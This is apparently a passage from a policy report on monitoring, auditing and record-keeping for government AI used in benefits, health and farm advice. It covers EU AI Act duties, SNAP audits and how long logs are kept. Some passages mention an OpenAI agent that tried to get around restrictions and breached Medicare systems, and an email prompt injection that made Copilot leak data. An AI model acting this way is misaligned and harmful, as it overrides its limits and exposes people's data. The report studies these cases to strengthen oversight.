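| Part of the question | For the UK housing-benefit model |
|---|---|
| Subject | Housing-benefit claims |
| Opportunity | The model scores the claim |
| Risk event | Officials investigate a claim that turns out to be correct |
| Timeframe | One year |

The question is how many correct housing-benefit claims officials investigate each year, among those the model scores. The published total of more than 200,000 over three years gives an average of about 67,000 a year. The number of people receiving the benefit, which the department publishes, would be a good proxy for exposure because the model scores all of them. But without a separate figure for each year, the analyst cannot determine a trend and has to abstain.

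The AIID entry dates the whole incident to June 2024, so a program that tallied harm by date would count no wrong flags in 2023 and 200,000 in 2024.

Exposure matters for this benefit because the government has been moving working-age claimants to Universal Credit. Suppose the figures for two years were as follows.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 2,500,000 | 1,500,000 |
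| Correct claims investigated | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Share of scored claims | 3.2% | 4.0% |

The trend is "concentrating" because each remaining claimant is more likely to face a needless investigation, even though the number of these investigations falls by a quarter. The department could present that fall as progress.

If each flagged claim were counted as an opportunity instead, the rate would be about two in three, but it would measure how accurate the flags are rather than how many claimants they affect.

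### Using the databases as evidence

A single well-documented entry can show that a type of failure exists. An official planning to automate fraud findings can learn from the MiDAS entry that a similar system accused thousands of innocent people, then follow the links to find out how.

Used with caution, the databases can also provide a lower bound on harm. The AIID accepts allegations and the OECD's monitor counts some events more than once, so a raw count can exceed the number of confirmed cases. Mengesha and colleagues argue that under-reporting is so severe that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. Government officials and researchers they interviewed thought even a lower bound would help with risk assessments.

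Trends are much less reliable. If $p$ is the share of harms that end up in the database, the number of entries changes between two periods by

$$\frac{N_2}{N_1}=\frac{H_2}{H_1}\times\frac{p_2}{p_1}.$$

Mengesha and colleagues note that a stable reporting bias cancels out. But a press scandal, a new reporting law or a few more active volunteers can change $p$, the share of harms that people report. If $p$ doubles, the number of entries doubles too, even if the systems are no more dangerous.

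The AIID's maintainers accept much of this criticism. Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database, co-wrote both the Mengesha paper and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The second paper states that incident databases cannot measure risk without knowledge of how common the systems are and how often people report incidents. But it points out that public-health officials also work with noisy, incomplete reports of disease. It proposes that expert panels combine incident data with their own knowledge to judge which of six phases a type of incident has reached, and tries this on self-driving cars and deepfakes.

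That is a sensible way to use imperfect data, but it requires experts who know how the systems behave in practice. If the owner of a benefits model withholds the number of people the model flags, outside experts could add little to the press reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues that finding patterns across incidents also requires a common taxonomy and reporting system, which the three databases do not share.

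Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that some harms are too diffuse or private for incident reports to capture, and recommend surveys and data from the providers instead. Harm from bad advice given by India's farm chatbots would be a good example, so agriculture's absence from the list of most affected domains is very weak evidence that the chatbots' advice is safe.

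## Legal duties to log, report and register government AI

The incident databases can collect only what someone has already made public. Legal duties can create records that would not otherwise exist and force agencies or their suppliers to show them to somebody. The European Union has the most detailed rules. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, central government instead issues instructions to its own agencies. New Zealand passed a law in 2026 specifically on automated benefit decisions.

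### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act of 2024 reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include evaluating whether people qualify for essential public benefits or health care, and granting, reducing, stopping or reclaiming those benefits. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which builds or supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds its own model has both sets of duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's full text with the July 2026 changes marked.

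| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, monitor the system and tell the people affected |
| 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use |
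| 49 | Provider and public body | Register the system and its use |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. For a benefits system, the provider largely decides which events to record. A log could comply without recording whether the official followed the system's recommendation or whether the recommendation was right, and measuring overreliance requires both.

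The six-month minimum is also short. Articles 19 and 26 require a period that suits the system's purpose, so a benefits agency may have to keep logs for longer. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. The first lawsuit against Michigan's MiDAS came 18 months after launch, by which time an agency that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the first year of them. Each body has to keep only the logs it controls, so a city that uses a system on the supplier's servers may have none.

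Article 72 requires providers to gather data on how their systems perform, including data from deployers, but it does not require random audits. A provider could rely heavily on complaints and successful appeals, which miss people who give up on challenging a decision. The July amendment dropped a planned compulsory monitoring template to give providers more flexibility. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. If each provider measures errors differently, regulators will struggle to compare systems.

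The assessment under Article 27 covers who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. The public body sends the results to its national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices AI products. The body then registers its use of the system in an EU database under Article 49, with a summary of the assessment. Anyone can read most of the database, but the entries for law enforcement, migration and border control are in a restricted section.

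A provider can decide that a system on the Annex III list performs only a narrow or preparatory task and is therefore not high-risk. The provider still has to register the system, but since the July amendment it no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. Regulators can ask for the full assessment, but journalists and claimants will find it harder to challenge the decision.

This exception does not cover systems that profile people, so the owners of most fraud-risk models should not be able to claim it. They could still argue that choosing a claim to investigate is not evaluating eligibility, and so is not on the list at all.

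### When the EU duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but the member states and the European Parliament insisted on fixed dates.

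If a system was on the market before the new rules apply, they will generally cover it only after its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale or into service before the rules apply. A supplier that sells a benefits system to one city in November 2027 could therefore sell the same design to other cities in 2029, and none of these systems would have to comply until August 2030. The Regulation does not specify whether yearly retraining on new data counts as a significant change.

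The amendment postpones Articles 6 to 27, but not the articles on registration, monitoring and incident reports. Those articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives for incident reporting. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system do not yet apply. This most likely means that nobody has to register a benefits system or report incidents involving one until December 2027.

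### What counts as a serious incident

According to DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the market surveillance authority. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after either of them became aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. OpenAI said it waited to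 report the Medicare breach because it wanted more facts, and this rule would remove that reason for waiting.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page offers draft guidance on these rules and a reporting template. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy among the draft's examples of malfunctions. A wrongly classified benefit claim would therefore count as a malfunction, but the provider would have to report it only if it led to one of the four harms.

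The Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission's page links to the draft but not a final version, so the examples are best treated as provisional.

### A wrongful benefit refusal and bad farm advice

Suppose that in 2028 a city in Portugal starts using a new AI system to assess claims for help with rent. The system misreads a mother's payslip, an official accepts the result, and she loses her flat.

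The system is high-risk, but the incident may not be reportable, because losing a benefit or a home is not on the list of serious harms. Her lawyer could argue that the city broke EU data-protection law by using inaccurate information about her, or that the eviction seriously damaged her health. Both arguments are plausible, but the provider first decides whether to report, and it has little reason to look for such arguments.

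The answer would be clearer if the system made this mistake mostly with names common in one ethnic minority, because EU law bans ethnic discrimination in social security. The city would have to tell the provider and the Portuguese authority, and the provider would have 15 days to report. The authority would inform the Commission and the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality regulator. But someone would have to compare many cases to see the pattern. The 15 days start when the provider or the city becomes aware of the incident, which may never happen if each family assumes its refusal was a one-off.

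If the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, the provider reports instead to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If that country is Ireland, the Irish authority receives the provider's report about a Portuguese family. The Portuguese authority should still hear from the city, if the city has identified the incident.

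The mother would not receive the report by either route, and the Act does not require anyone to publish it. The city must tell her that it used a high-risk system, and she can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

Suppose a ministry's chatbot tells a grower to spray ten times the correct dose of a pesticide, which kills the crop. This may well be serious harm to property, but Article 73 does not require a report, because it covers only high-risk systems and farm advice is not listed as high-risk. The grower must still be told that the adviser is an AI system. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists this among the duties that the amendment did not delay. The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, but they would rarely hear about a case like this.

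| | Wrongful refusal of help with rent | Bad spraying advice |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | Yes | No |
| Compulsory logs | At least six months | None under the Act |
| Assessment and registration | Both | Neither |
| Reportable under Article 73 | Only if it breached EU rights law or led to another listed harm | No, however large the loss |
| Who sees the report | Regulators, rights bodies and the Commission | Nobody, because there is no report |
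| What the person learns | That the city used a high-risk system | That the adviser is an AI system |

### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

The White House memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for how federal agencies manage their own AI. Agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. The safeguards include the testing, monitoring and human oversight that Veterans Affairs had to provide for its AI scribe, and a way for people to appeal. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement in writing.

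Most agencies must also publish a list of their AI uses every year. Outsiders learned from this inventory that agencies had left out required risk information for most of the high-impact uses already deployed. Europeans will not have a comparable public list before December 2027.

The inventory does not show how often a system is wrong or how many people it affects. The memorandum requires agencies to monitor their systems for adverse effects, but it does not create a public record of incidents. Agencies also categorize their own uses of AI, which is why the safeguards did not apply to the chatbots at Veterans Affairs. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish inventories. The memorandum also does not bind the states, so it would not have covered Michigan's MiDAS system.

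### The UK's transparency standard

UK government departments publish records of their tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. It covers central government departments and any of their arm's-length bodies that serve the public. Local councils can choose whether to take part.

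Whether a tool needs a record depends on how a department uses it. Software that turns handwriting into text needs no record if it digitises an archive, but does need one if it reads application forms, because it might misread some people's handwriting more often than others'. Under the policy, software that matches records belonging to the same person is out of scope if it only cleans up a database. Telangana's ration-card system also began with matching, so a British department would have to recognise when the cleaned-up database was being used to decide who gets a benefit.

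Civil servants' occasional use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise internal meetings is also exempt. This is sensible for a planning meeting, but it is less clear what happens when a caseworker uses Copilot to summarise an interview with a claimant and relies on the summary to make a decision. The Veterans Affairs chatbots spread through this kind of informal use.

A record describes the tool, its purpose, its owner and its role in the decision, but does not log individual cases. Departments can also withhold anything they could refuse to release under freedom-of-information law. The policy advises them to give less detail rather than leave a field blank, but the DWP withheld even the number of requests that its advances model flags.

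Without a full count of the UK government's AI tools, it is unclear whether the published records cover most of the relevant ones or a small fraction. In May 2025, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) announced 26 records from central government over the previous few months and ten from devolved and local government. In January 2026, an MP asked how many AI tools central government was using. The minister, Murray (2026), replied in *Government Departments* in February that "no single mandated reporting mechanism" counts them all. When asked separately whether the government keeps a register of its AI systems, Murray pointed to the same published records.

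The standard is a policy, not a law, and the government enforces it mainly through spending approvals. Murray told parliament that a team seeking money for a tool within the standard's scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), the UK government's instructions to departments, is less strict. It asks about the commitment only for riskier or more closely controlled spending, and says that answering "no" "will not lead to an automatic rejection". The check also doesn't apply to a tool that is already running and needs no new money.

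### Australia and New Zealand

Australia's federal agencies follow a government-wide policy on responsible AI use, which the government tightened in December 2025. Each agency must name officials accountable for AI and publish a statement about how it uses the technology. The newer version also requires an internal register of AI uses and an impact assessment for riskier uses. The policy does not apply to the defence portfolio or the intelligence agencies.

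The public can see the statement, which describes AI use in general terms, but not the register. Someone who receives a debt notice could learn from it that the agency uses AI to support decisions, but not whether a particular model had selected their file. The policy also would not have helped with the Medicare breach, because no Australian agency was using OpenAI's agent. The government's planned rules for AI developers fit that case better.

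New Zealand's law is aimed at benefit decisions, so it leaves out clinical notes and farm advice. How much such a law can achieve depends on how it defines "automated". Robodebt would be easy to classify. Poland's job centres would be harder, because an official approved every profile but almost never changed one. If a law applies only when no person takes part, an agency can avoid it by having an official sign off on each decision.

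| | What it makes visible | To whom | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Registered systems and summaries of assessments | The public | Uses outside the high-risk list, such as farm advice |
| | Serious incidents | Regulators, rights bodies and the Commission | Harms outside the four categories, and harms nobody notices |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | A yearly list of AI uses, with some details of safeguards | The public | Error rates, incidents and state programmes |
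| UK transparency standard | A description of each tool | The public | Case records, most local government and any tool without a record |
| Australian policy | A general statement | The public | The names and results of individual systems |
| | A register of uses | Officials | Defence and intelligence |

None of these four regimes gives the public a list of incidents. India has proposed a national database, but has not yet specified who would have to report to it.

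### The case for lighter duties

The EU said it postponed its rules because technical standards were late and many national regulators were not ready, which made compliance more costly and burdensome than expected. A company or agency that built a logging system in 2026 might have had to rebuild it once the standards came out. Reporting also serves no purpose if the regulator meant to receive the reports does not yet exist.

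The staff time required is a weaker objection to registration. According to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. At five hours each, 1,000 records would take 5,000 hours, or roughly three people working full-time for a year. Gathering the information and getting approval take longer, but a department that cannot easily find out what its own tool does has a more serious problem than the time spent on registration.

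Incident reports are more expensive because someone has to investigate each case. If a system handles a million claims a year and wrongly refuses 1% of them, a duty to report every error would produce 10,000 reports from that system alone, and regulators could miss the serious cases among them. This is a good reason to limit individual reports to serious harm, as the EU does, but it leaves ordinary wrongful refusals uncounted. A yearly total estimated from a random sample would include them at much lower cost.

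Another complaint is that agencies have to report the same thing several times. A single mistake could require a hospital to report separately under medical-device, data-protection and AI law. The EU has reduced some of this duplication without dropping the duty to report. If other EU rules already require equivalent incident reports, the AI Act generally requires reports only of incidents that concern fundamental rights. The July amendment also lets public bodies refer to their data-protection assessments instead of repeating the analysis.

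An assessment can also do harm by delaying a tool that would have helped people. An accurate monsoon forecast is of little use to a farmer after sowing, for example, though the EU's high-risk list already leaves out such forecasts. For benefits, an assessment covers who could be harmed and how they can complain, and an agency ought to know both before it starts refusing claims.

Critics of the British approach want much heavier duties. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, calls for compulsory incident reporting, regular audits and an independent regulator that answers to parliament. It also proposes that approvals for AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights should expire unless the government renews them. The paper argues that regulation need not hold back innovation, and that members of the public should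 not have to discover and challenge harmful systems themselves.

That last argument fits the evidence well. Few of the people MiDAS accused managed to appeal, and officials refused Bismillah Bee a ration card even after she found the car's real owner. The case for an independent regulator is less certain, because the regulator would depend on the same records as everyone else. After Australia's Ombudsman opened an investigation into Robodebt in 2017, an official misled the Ombudsman.

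Postponing the EU's rules can cause a permanent loss of evidence, even though supporters of lighter duties can reply that the rules are only delayed. A city that starts using a benefits system in 2027 may have no duty under the Act to keep its logs until August 2030. If researchers discover in 2031 that the system was wrongly refusing people from the start, the city will be unable to recreate any logs it didn't keep, though it can still pay the people it is able to identify.

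## What the cases share, and the monitoring, reporting and retention they call for

The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is shorter than the delay before the first warning in most of the welfare cases. The table below covers the deployments with a known timeline, plus the OpenAI agent. Delays are measured from launch unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Failure type | First dated signal | Who found it | Delay | Tests failed |
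|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | Broad-only misalignment | Lawsuit | Plaintiffs | 18 months; 22 to shutdown | Right answer; outside access until the lawsuits |
| Robodebt, Australia | Broad-only misalignment | Tribunal rulings | Claimants who appealed | 6–17 months; 52 to the end | Right answer, except on appeal; outside access until the inquiry |
| Rotterdam's fraud model | Broad-only misalignment | External audit | Auditors, then journalists | Up to 4 years | Right answer |
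| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Needless investigations in a pilot | Pilot results | The city | Under 6 months | None outright |
| UK housing-benefit model | Needless investigations | Press reports | Department's reviewers, then the press | 3 years to publication | Right answer for unflagged claims; outside access |
| VA's chatbots | None established | Official warning | Inspector general | 30 months after VA's own guidance named the risk | All but outside access |
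| Penda's AI Consult | Ordinary errors; ignored alerts | Log of unresolved alerts | Penda's staff | Weeks | None outright |
| WISeR, US Medicare | Late answers; wrong denials unproven | Unsent decision letters | CMS | Under 2 months | Right answer; outside access |
| India's farm chatbots | None established | None | Nobody | Unknown | Tracing; right answer; exposure |
| Telangana's ration cards | Harmful failure; overreliance | Court case | An activist | About 4 years; 6 to court-ordered checks | Right answer; outside access |
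| OpenAI's agent | Narrow misalignment | A similar hack | OpenAI | 54 days after the breach; 97 to the public | Exposure; outside access |

In eight of the eleven cases, the right answers were unknown because nobody had checked a fair sample of decisions against an independent standard. The agencies' own figures could therefore look normal or even good when decisions were wrong, so the first sign of a problem tended to come from outsiders.

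Amsterdam, Penda and OpenAI found their own problems within months because they recorded what their systems did and checked the records. CMS noticed the unsent letters quickly because a missing letter shows up as a gap in a log. Someone has to reopen the medical file to discover a wrong denial.

These delays are probably shorter than the true average, since the table can date only the failures that someone found.

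### A monthly random audit

The United States already audits a large random sample of benefit decisions. The Quality Control system for SNAP, the food-assistance programme, checks whether states paid the right amount, and it works the same way whether a caseworker or a computer made the decision.

Under the federal regulation *§ 275.11 Sampling* (eCFR), each state draws about a twelfth of its yearly sample every month. It takes separate samples of households that receive benefits and of decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits. A large state must review at least 2,400 households and 800 decisions each year. It can reduce these numbers to 1,020 and 680 if it promises not to dispute its error rate on the grounds that the sample was small. Reviewers may not swap a difficult case for an easier one.

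*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how state auditors re-examine the file of a household in the sample, interview the household again and collect new information about its circumstances. The auditors record where each error occurred, such as in wages or housing costs, and its cause, such as a typing mistake or income the household never reported.

Federal staff then re-review some of the cases, about half according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Quality Control* and about a third according to Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*. The resulting payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid. It excludes errors below a threshold, which was $58 for fiscal year 2026. The national rate for 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion,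 according to USDA (2026).

A review takes about nine hours. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate the yearly cost at $92 million and $108.5 million, roughly 0.1% of the benefits paid. In 2023, reviews of 45,467 cases were enough to produce error rates for a programme serving 22.2 million households.

An agency that uses AI could copy most of this design. The cause codes would help it tell whether an error came from a bad rule, a bad input, or an official who accepted a bad recommendation. The sample of refusals matters most, because it can include people who no longer appear in the agency's other records, like the families in Telangana who lost their ration cards.

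Audit data are also useful for testing new tools. Chohlas-Wood used SNAP's public audit files to simulate ways of catching mistakes before payment. In the simulation, checking cases with high risk scores cost about seven times as much as combining those scores with AI that flagged specific discrepancies. Chohlas-Wood assumed how accurate the AI would be, so a state would still need to test a real tool. But the cause codes in the audit files made it possible to exclude errors that no AI could find by reading the case file, such as wages from a job the applicant never mentioned.

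### What went wrong with SNAP's audits

The regulation excludes households under investigation for an intentional violation and some that are appealing a cut in benefits. If an agency copied these exclusions when auditing a fraud model, it would leave out many of the people the model had flagged.

The payment error rate also excludes wrong refusals. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* describes a separate error rate for denials, suspensions and terminations. In 2024 that rate was 43.81% nationally and 82.30% in Georgia, according to a table from North Carolina's health department, NCDHHS's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*. It includes refusals that broke procedure as well as those that reached the wrong result, so the national figure does not mean that 44% of refused households were eligible. An AI audit should report procedural errors and wrong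 results separately, because a procedural error does not necessarily deprive an eligible family of food benefits.

From October 2027, most states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay between 5% and 15% of their residents' benefits, with the share set by that rate alone. Corinth (2026), in *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing*, points out that this gives states a reason to avoid enrolling households whose benefits are hard to calculate. So far, Corinth has found no link between the strength of a state's incentive and the fall in its caseload.

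Corinth also notes that a modest overpayment can lower the error rate more than an accurate payment does. Suppose a state pays $20 million in benefits in a month, $2 million of it in error, and pays 80,000 households exactly the right amount. If it gives each of those households an extra $50, the overpayments are below the threshold, so they do not count as errors. Total benefits rise to $24 million and the error rate falls from 10% to 8.3%, even though more households now get the wrong amount. The audited error rate can therefore become a misspecified objective.

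States have also interfered with the reviews. In 2015 the USDA Office of Inspector General found that all eight states it visited had used consultants or committees to reduce the number of errors reviewers found, rather than report them. The reported national error rate for 2013 was 3.2%, the lowest on record, and the inspectors concluded that it understated the true rate. USDA's food service objected that the inspectors had misunderstood its policies and examined few cases. The inspectors replied that they had chosen the cases at random.

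USDA could not publish a national error rate for 2015 or 2016 because the data were poor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*. Three state agencies later settled claims that they had falsified audit data to win federal bonuses.

The inspectors recommended that USDA consider having its own staff or a third party do all the reviews. That is a good model for AI audits too. Neither the supplier nor the office that runs the system should choose the cases or decide what counts as an error.

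### How many cases to audit

If auditors check $n$ randomly chosen decisions and a share $p$ are wrong, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 1,000 cases and an error rate of 1%, this gives

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.01\times0.99}{1000}}\approx0.6\text{ percentage points}.$$

With so few errors, the plausible range for the true error rate is lopsided, from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The size of the programme barely affects precision, so a sample of 1,000 cases gives almost the same precision for a city as for a country.

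If auditors find no errors at all, they can calculate the highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none. For 3,000 cases,

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%.$$

An agency that spreads its audit over the year can detect a sudden rise in errors as well as measure the error rate. Auditing 1,000 cases a year means checking about 83 a month. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the agency will find four or more errors in only about one month in 100. If a software update raises the error rate to 10%, the agency has a 97% chance of finding at least four errors in the first month after the update.

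Even a tiny audit would have exposed a failure as bad as MiDAS. Reviewers reversed 85% of the computer-only fraud findings they re-examined, so a random sample of ten such findings would have contained about eight or nine that the agency could not support. But the auditors would have had to judge intent as the law defines it. Michigan's own staff used the same logic trees as the computer, so they could have approved the same mistakes.

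Measuring errors in money requires larger samples because a few expensive errors can outweigh hundreds of correctly handled cases, as explained in *What to Know About the SNAP PER* by APHSA, an association of state and local welfare agencies. The national SNAP estimate for 2023 had a margin of error of about 0.5 percentage points, according to the federal page *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*. But the margin for a typical state was about 2.2 points either way, and the error-rate bands that will determine each state's bill are only two points wide. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that if the new rules had applied to Illinois, which had an error rate of 9.91%, chance alone would have given it nearly even odds of owing 10% or 15% of benefits.

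An agency should choose a sample large enough to give reliable results for the smallest group or region it might act on. SNAP's older penalty rules offer a fairer way to handle the remaining uncertainty. Under those rules, USDA could fine a state only if the low end of the margin of error around its payment error rate exceeded a limit for two years in a row.

No affordable audit will measure harms as rare as the break-ins by OpenAI's agents.

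### Checks for each type of failure

An audit can establish that decisions are wrong without explaining why. Each type of failure needs its own check.

| Failure type | Additional check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified objective | Compare what the system scores or pays for with the legal or public goal, using the same cases | Fraud findings against evidence of intent in Michigan |
| Specification gaming | Compare the system's scores with audited quality, and count its attempts to get around restrictions | The OpenAI agent's failed attempts before the Medicare breach |
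| Overreliance | Record officials' own judgement before they see the AI's, for a random sample of cases | Caseworkers who gave up correct answers in the SNAP chatbot trial |
| Harmful failure | Follow up on what happened to people, and test incoming data for sudden changes | The false zeros in Allegheny County |

An agency could also measure overreliance directly by showing officials deliberately wrong recommendations about old cases whose outcomes are known. Officials may be more careful if they realize they are being tested, so overreliance in a busy office would likely be at least as high as the test measures.

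To guard against gaming, the agency should keep the audit results away from the people or software that the score rewards. At Penda, outside physicians provided this kind of independent check by rating clinicians' notes.

### Reports from staff, the public and developers

Audits measure common errors well, but people often discover unexpected problems by noticing something odd. Three groups are well placed to notice different things.

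| Source | Likely to notice | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Invented facts, missing data and near misses that they corrected | Errors they accepted, and harm after the case closes |
| Affected people | Wrong facts about themselves, lost benefits and bad advice | AI's role, and harm that looks like bad luck |
| Developers | Faults across many customers, and actions by agents outside the agency | Local rules and what happened to the person |

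VA staff had a working system for reporting medical errors, but it gave them no way to select AI as a cause. The simplest remedy is for software to fill in whether AI was involved and which version was used, so that staff only have to describe what went wrong.

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose collecting reports from the public about one system and analysing them together. People report specific experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns trigger action. The administrator can be the developer, an organization that uses the system or an outside body.

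Two American reporting systems show why the last two parts matter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the financial companies concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from those trends. The vaccine reporting system VAERS is instead used to look for side effects that people report unusually often. Doctors had noticed heart inflammation in individual patients after COVID-19 vaccination, and analysis of the combined reports helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men.

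Australia handled Robodebt appeals one by one, much as the American bureau handles complaints. If someone had been responsible for counting the rulings against averaging, and a set number had triggered a legal review, the scheme could have ended much sooner.

Suppose an AI system makes 100,000 benefit decisions a month, which usually prompt 20 reports of wrong refusals. After an update, the number of reports rises to 60, far more than chance would explain. The update may have made the system worse, or a news story may have encouraged more people to complain. The agency could find out which by auditing a few hundred randomly chosen decisions by the new version.

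Dai and colleagues acknowledge that reports are one-sided, that some groups report more than others, and that organized campaigns can flood a system with complaints. People who don't know AI was involved could still report mistakes if agencies printed a case number on every decision letter. A claimant could report that "the car isn't mine", and the agency would use the number to check whether software had made the match.

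The administrator also needs independence and access to records. A developer can see its logs but may ignore embarrassing reports, while outside projects often lack data and run out of money. An ombudsman with a legal right to the logs would avoid both problems, provided the agency answered truthfully.

Developer notices are essential when an agency does not know it has been exposed to an AI system. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach shows that a notice should go to a security contact who is on duty, state at the start that an AI system has already gained access, and arrive before the investigation is complete.

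Few laws require such notices. Mengesha and colleagues found that, outside the EU, only California and (from 2027) New York had mandated AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. Both laws apply to a few leading developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control, and neither requires public disclosure.

Whoever files a report, the finished version should contain the same fields.

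| Field | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Case or run number, date of the event and date someone noticed it | Software and reporter |
| Description of what happened and how they noticed | Reporter |
| Actual or possible harm, and the number of people affected | Reporter, then investigator |
| AI's role: confirmed, suspected or unknown | Investigator |
| Exact model and system version, with settings | Provider |
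| Tools the AI could use, and what it did with them | Provider and deployer |
| Relevant log entries, with personal details removed | Deployer |
| Number of similar decisions by the same version | Deployer |

The fields for version, settings, tools and redacted logs follow the recommendations in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. The last field provides the exposure figure that public incident databases usually lack. A claimant should be able to submit a report with only a case number and a description, because requiring every field would result in very few reports.

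### What to keep

An investigator needs six kinds of record to reconstruct a decision.

| Record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Input | The data and documents as the system received them, including any errors |
| Prompt | The user's request and the standing instructions behind it |
| Output | The text, score or recommendation exactly as the user saw it |
| Model version | The version number, a list of changes and, if possible, a working copy |
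| User action | Edits, acceptance or rejection, with the time |
| Outcome | Appeals, audit results, corrections and later harm |

For an AI agent, the agency or supplier should also keep a record of each tool call, the tool's response and any written reasoning. In 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that public accounts of this flaw do not establish whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a legitimate request or recognized them as foreign and followed them anyway. Logs of its reasoning might help settle the question, though a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

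A working copy of the model lets investigators run the same case again and test what would have changed the result. An agency that rents a model through the internet may be unable to keep a copy, so its contract should require the supplier to preserve old versions for investigators. The agency should also keep its own logs, because some AI companies agree not to store approved customers' conversations. This protects privacy but could leave investigators with no records to examine.

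### How long to keep it

The records have to survive until someone notices a problem and orders the agency to stop deleting them. If $D$ is the delay before the first signal and $A$ is the time needed to issue that order, the retention period $T$ should satisfy

$$T\ge D+A.$$

The longest delays to a first signal in the table are about four years, in Rotterdam and Telangana. Adding a year for officials or a court to act gives a retention period of five years. A six-month limit would have preserved the first records in Amsterdam, at Penda and at OpenAI, but not in Michigan. OpenAI found the Medicare breach after 54 days, which it could not have done if it had deleted its records after 30 days, the default period that Anthropic applied to stored customer data in 2025.

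The five-year retention period is a judgement based on a few cases. Keeping everything for that long would create a large store of sensitive information, so different records can have different limits.

| Record | Retention period |
|---|---|
| Short entry for every decision: version, time, output, user action and outcome | 5 years |
| Full record of every refusal, debt or accusation | 5 years |
| Full record of a random 1% of other decisions | 5 years |
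| Full record of all remaining decisions | 6 months |
| Anything relevant to an open appeal, audit or incident | Until the matter closes, if later |

A system that makes a million favourable decisions a year would keep 10,000 full records from the 1% random sample, enough for several large audits. A smaller system would need to keep a higher percentage. Keeping the full record of every refusal, rather than a random sample, lets each person affected challenge the decision.

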